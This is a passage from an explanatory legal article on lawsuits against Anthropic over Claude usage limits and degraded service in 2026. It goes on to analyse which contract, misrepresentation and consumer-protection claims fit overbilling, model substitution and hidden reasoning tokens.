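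In a November 6 ruling, available as Justia's *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss*, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse found the advertising "plausibly misleading" because customers who pay by the month could reasonably expect five or 20 times more usage per month. Infobae's *Juez permitió seguir una demanda contra Anthropic por la publicidad* (2026) reports that the explanation of session limits was two hyperlinks away from the main sales pages, and that customers could subscribe without opening it.

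| Claim | Result on November 6 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Proceeds | The contract may include the sales pages, because Anthropic's terms refer to the ordering process for details |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Proceeds | The advertising is plausibly misleading |
| California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, Smith | Proceeds | Using Claude for education is not commercial use |
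| The same act, Kahn | Dismissed | He did not show that his programming was personal and not commercial |
| Unfair competition and false advertising laws | Dismissed | The plaintiffs did not show that they could seek an injunction or that damages would be inadequate |
| Breach of good faith | Dismissed | The terms allow Anthropic to change usage limits, and Max still gives more weekly usage than Pro |

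The plaintiffs may amend the claims that Judge Tse dismissed. At this stage, a court assumes that the complaint's factual allegations are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Tse has not found that Anthropic deceived anyone or broke a contract, and he has not certified a class. According to Infobae, he thinks the linked explanation may still help Anthropic's defense later.

### The litigation over degraded service

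Other subscribers are suing over the problems of spring 2026. In July, Varona (2026) reported that a subscriber alleged Anthropic owed its customers for reduced access and for decisions that had made Claude worse. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026) describes a complaint by Isabelo Pascual, who says that Anthropic charged customers in full but delivered less than they had paid for.

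Pascual objects to a change on March 26 that used up session limits faster during weekday peak hours. On the same day, Anthropic released the faulty change that deleted old reasoning, which also drained allowances. A subscriber who noticed the faster drain in late March could not have told from the usage meter how much each change contributed. The distinction matters in court because the first change was a decision about limits, which Anthropic's terms may allow, and the second was a bug.

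According to Panin, the claims are now consolidated as *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation* and cover the period from March 4, 2026, when Anthropic lowered the default effort, to May 6, 2026, when it raised its usage limits. Panin, writing on November 16, reports no ruling.

Anthropic conceded in its April account that three changes hurt the product, which helps the plaintiffs on that point. The account doesn't settle whether customers were entitled to anything better, how much each subscriber lost, or whether resetting the limits was enough compensation. The argument that Anthropic hid the changes is weaker for the new default effort, which it announced in the product, than for the bug, which it described publicly about two weeks after fixing it.

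### Which claims fit overbilling and substitution

Overbilling is mainly a contract issue, because the customer agreed to pay a stated price for a stated quantity and the provider charged for more. A contract claim generally doesn't require proof of intent, so it covers a software fault as well as fraud. Duplicate charges are the easiest to prove because the customer's log and the invoice may be enough. An inflated count of hidden tokens is also a breach if the contract sets a price per token generated, but the evidence is on the provider's servers. The false usage record could also support a misrepresentation claim.

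When the dispute is about model substitution, the provider's description of the product matters more. A provider that names one model and delivers another may breach the contract, and the model name in the response may be a misrepresentation that the customer relied on. Negligent misrepresentation requires only that the provider had no reasonable basis for its statement. Fraud requires proof that the provider knew the statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, so a statistical test alone will rarely establish it. A relay that unknowingly forwarded another relay's substitute might still be liable under the contract.

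Consumer-protection law is useful mainly to individuals. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act covers personal use, and the dismissal of Kahn's claim shows that a programmer may have to explain what the code was for. A company that buys API access for its business will usually need to rely on contract and misrepresentation claims instead.

Changes in effort, limits or serving software are harder to challenge if the terms reserve the right to make them, as the failed good-faith claim in the Max case illustrates. The customer needs to show that the provider broke a more specific promise. The contract claim in that case survived, which suggests that a sales page can sometimes contain such a promise. Needless reasoning is even harder to challenge, because a provider that bills accurately for real tokens has delivered what a per-token contract describes. If the provider secretly instructed the model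 to think longer, the customer might have a claim for concealment or bad faith. Otherwise, the customer would probably need a term that limits reasoning or ties payment to results.

These distinctions follow California law and general contract principles, but a contract may choose the law of another state or country. In American civil cases, the plaintiff normally has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The 46% from a single positive test would fall short of that standard even if a court accepted the calculation. To start a case, however, the complaint only has to be plausible. If the case survives dismissal, the customer can demand the provider's internal records, which would be better evidence about hidden tokens than many more outside tests.
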